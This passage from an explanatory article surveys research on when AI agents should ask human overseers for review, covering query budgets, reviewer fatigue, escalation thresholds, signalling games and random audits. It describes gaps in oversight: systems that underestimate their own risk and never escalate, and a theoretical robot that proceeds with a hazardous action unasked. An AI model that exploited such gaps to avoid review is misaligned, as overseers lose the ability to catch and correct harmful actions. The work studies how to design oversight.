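A label can resolve uncertainty without changing what the policy does. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, therefore judged labels by the resulting policy. They took recorded behaviour from simulated environments, revealed the true reward in only some situations, filled in a default such as zero for the rest, and trained a policy on this data.

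No simple rule for choosing which situations to label worked everywhere. In an environment with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling a random half of the situations led to an average return of 0.7 out of 1. Favouring the situations that appeared most often in the recordings led to only 0.2, because the recordings rarely showed the passage. In an environment with a simulated cliff, favouring frequent situations did better, with −166 compared with −1,236 for random labelling.

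The researchers also searched directly for the best set of labels. There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of 50 situations to label. A greedy search adds one label at a time, always the one that raises the policy's return most, and needs only 950 trials. It came close to the best possible result in many cases. But each trial involves training a new policy and requires its true return, and developers who depend on human labels usually don't have that return.

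The best sets covered situations along the most rewarding route and nearby ones from which the policy had to recover. They also included situations with penalties, even when few labels were available. At the online shop, this would favour labelling destructive commands early, although they are a tiny share of what the assistant does.

#### Learning progress

Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested SPARQ, a method that queries the overseer when the policy's results get worse by more than a set amount or have not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits before querying again, and stops querying when a fixed budget of queries runs out. In the test, the policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, and an idealized "oracle" replaced the human overseer.

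| When the policy asked for help | Share of the query budget used | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
| Always | 26.6% | 100% |
| At random | 12.6% | 100% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 13.2% | 100% |

SPARQ needed half as many queries as constant asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H suggest that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. They expect SPARQ to have an advantage in harder tasks but have not tested this.

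Such a rule also needs an accurate measure of progress. A rule based on the reward model's score would not trigger a request during over-optimization, because that score keeps rising.

### How much is a review worth?

Once a policy is in use, developers can compare the harm a review would prevent with the time it takes. The average value of a review is

chance of harm × cost of the harm × share of such harms the reviewer prevents

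Suppose one of the assistant's commands has a 1% chance of causing damage that would take 500 minutes to repair, and the engineer would prevent 60% of such damage by reviewing the command. Her review then saves an average of 0.01 × 500 × 0.6 = 3 minutes. If it takes her 2 minutes, the assistant should ask for it. If fatigue lowers the share she prevents to 30%, the review saves only 1.5 minutes, and the assistant should not ask.

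The command would still cause an average of 5 minutes of damage, so the developers may prefer to block it, test it on a copy of the data or ask someone less tired.

Dividing the review time by the product of the other two quantities gives the lowest risk that justifies asking. That risk is 2 ÷ (500 × 0.6), or about 0.67%, for the alert engineer and 1.33% for the tired one. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, reviewing the original command would be worth about 41 seconds.

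A fuller calculation would subtract the time lost to mistaken refusals. If the engineer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless commands, and each mistaken refusal wastes 10 minutes, the team loses about 0.5 minutes per review. The alert engineer's net gain then falls from 1 minute to 0.5.

### How does the number of requests change the answer?

Each request also leaves the reviewer with less attention for the others. Suppose every request carries the same 1% risk as before, and the engineer's average prevention rate for the day is 60% minus 0.3 percentage points per request she receives.

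| Requests per day | Harm prevented | Value of each review | Net gain for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 2.85 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 30 | 51% | 2.55 minutes | 16.5 minutes |
| 60 | 42% | 2.10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 30% | 1.50 minutes | −50 minutes |

At 60 requests, each review still saves slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes, so a rule that considers requests one at a time would send the engineer all 60. But she would save more time overall with 30, because the extra requests make her less careful with the rest. The best number in this example is about 33.

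*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. A language model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, if she reviewed everything |
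|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe in all three cases. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. No one has yet measured how real reviewers of agents' actions tire. The percentages also depend on the test set, in which about two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels. In ordinary work, where few actions are dangerous, the safest share to escalate could be much lower.

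### When several agents share one person

A person who runs several agents has to divide her attention between them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

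An agent should become less willing to search after each failure, because the answer may not be there to find. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose the shop's assistant needs to know whether customers may place two identical orders within a minute. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.5, its first search has a 40% chance of success. That chance falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two, and 17% after three. At some point, asking the engineer becomes a better choice than searching again.

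The best time for an agent to ask a person a question depends on more than its uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the person can answer while it continues. Which question the person should answer first also depends on the others waiting, so no method that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other if they shared one person's attention, then use these delays to plan for all the tasks together. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Costs were 18–31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. They assume the person always answers correctly, however many questions she gets, so their model accounts for delay but not fatigue.

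### What does a request tell the overseer?

An overseer may have to decide whether to trust an action she can't inspect. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses this as a game between a person and an AI system that share the same goal but have different information. The AI system either acts or asks. The person either trusts the proposed action or oversees it, which in the simplest version lets her stop it. If the AI system acts without asking, she has no chance to intervene.

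In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the human operator can't see. She knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot doesn't. For her, the action is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound, −840 if the bracket is failing, and 0 if she stops it. Before any request, she believes there is a 30% chance that the bracket is failing, so the action's expected value is

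0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

This is above zero, so she would let the robot go ahead. If she treats requests as routine, a request won't change her mind. Asking then incurs a penalty of 100 and achieves nothing, so the robot's best choice is to act, even though its sensors show that the action is dangerous.

The result is different if the robot and its operator both understand that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the action is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot must allow for a 50% chance that its operator would not want to stop, but asking about a hazard still gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

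Unnecessary requests weaken this signal. The operator should stop the action if the chance of a hazard is above 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%. Suppose the robot asks before every hazardous action and some safe ones. If 30% of actions are hazardous, it can ask before 80% of the safe ones and a request will still raise the chance of a hazard above 34%, but if only 1% are hazardous, it can ask before fewer than 2% of the safe ones. When harm is rare, an overseer who is prompted before every command learns almost nothing about which commands are dangerous.

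An operator who ignores a robot's requests may learn to take them seriously after seeing what happens when she approves them. Tong shows that asking can be worthwhile for the robot even when she will ignore the first request, because the request makes her more cautious in later rounds. These results are theoretical and assume that the robot shares her goals and correctly recognizes the danger.

### Sending part of a judgement to a person

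Developers can also ask a person about only part of the work. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model rated ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity. A selection rule then chose a few aspects for human judgement, and a statistical model combined all the ratings to predict the average score the reviewers gave the paper.

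In its simplest form, the rule favours aspects where human judgement varies in ways that developers can't predict from the AI's ratings, and where that variation affects the final score. A large disagreement between people and the AI is not enough. If the AI always rates clarity two points too high, developers can subtract two points without asking anyone. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave worse results than this rule.

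With three human judgements per paper, the predictions were off by 0.475 points on average in the best case, compared with 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and no AI ratings. With AI ratings alone, the error was about 0.70. But the rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist of these three did just as well, so the study doesn't show a benefit from adapting the choice to each paper.

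A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and those reviewers had already considered the whole paper, so no reviewer actually answered three questions instead of ten. Tan and colleagues say these results are probably optimistic, and they make no claim about hours saved.

### Letting a second model call for help

In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan trained a separate model, called the gating agent, to decide when a person should take over from a policy that is learning to drive. After each handover, the person says whether it was necessary, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this turn went better than their previous one. The gating agent uses these answers to estimate the long-term value of handing over and of letting the policy continue, and chooses the option with the higher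 value.

The driving policy receives a reward of −1 for the action just before a handover and 0 for its other actions. It therefore learns to avoid situations where it needs help, and it does so without copying the person's driving, which may be poor.

Students with little or no experience of the driving simulator took part, and the researchers added random delays to the controls. The table compares their method with four others. The success rates are for the trained policy driving alone on new roads.

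| How the person became involved | Steps she watched or drove | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| She monitored constantly (two methods) | 20,000 | 17% and 19% |
| The system called her when it was uncertain | 17,300 | 0% |
| The system imitated earlier human interventions | 9,400 | 0% |
| The gating agent called her | 7,900 | 40% |

The gating agent reduced human involvement by about 60% compared with constant monitoring, although the step count may leave out the time people spent answering queries. The resulting policy still failed on most drives and had a higher safety cost per test drive than one of the constantly monitored policies (5.8 vs. 3.9). Xue and colleagues ran only three training runs per method, and their other experiments, on robot locomotion, used simulated people.

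### What if the system doesn't recognize its own error?

All of these escalation methods depend on the system recognizing its own errors, because otherwise it will not ask for help. Suppose the shop's assistant estimates a command's risk at 0.01% when it is 1%. It calculates that a review is worth 0.0001 × 500 × 0.6 = 0.03 minutes, or about two seconds, so it runs the command without review.

Measuring uncertainty doesn't solve this, because a policy can be confident and wrong. In one of Xue and colleagues' recorded drives, the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but a system that requests help when uncertain was unlikely to request it. Their gating agent has a related gap because people judged only the handovers it requested and never directly marked the moments when it should have requested one but didn't.

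Random audits can find some of these errors because they don't depend on the system's own estimate of risk. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review, which also provides fresh data for improving the selection rule. If an audit samples each action independently with probability a, and the reviewer recognizes every failure she sees, the chance of catching a failure that occurs n times is

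1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a failure occurs 50 times and reviewers audit a random 1% of cases, the chance that the audit includes at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table also shows the chance of catching at least one if the reviewer recognizes only 60% of the failures she sees.

| Share of actions audited | Chance of catching it, perfect reviewer | Chance if she recognizes 60% |
|---|---|---|
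| 1% | 39% | 26% |
| 2% | 64% | 45% |
| 5% | 92% | 78% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |

The chance of catching failures also depends on how the auditor samples. If all 50 failures happen in one session and the auditor reads a random 1% of sessions in full, the chance of catching them is 1%.

An audit after the fact also can't prevent the failures that happen before the first one is caught. If a perfect reviewer audits a random 1% of cases, a repeated failure is caught on its 100th occurrence on average. A failure that happens only once, such as the deletion of a payment database, has a 1% chance of being sampled, so the audit offers little protection against it.

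Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which rare but serious matters people must always review, because a learned selection rule can miss them. Their own rule never selected a paper's ethics for human judgement, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics, which left almost no variation to learn from. At the shop, the developers could require approval for every deletion of live payment records, regardless of the assistant's risk estimate.

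Audits can also test whether the remaining actions are safe enough to skip. For the alert engineer, a review was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.67%. To show with 95% confidence that the average risk of unreviewed commands is below that, she would need to audit about 450 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful. At two minutes each, the audit would take 15 hours, and she would have to recognize every harmful command in the sample.
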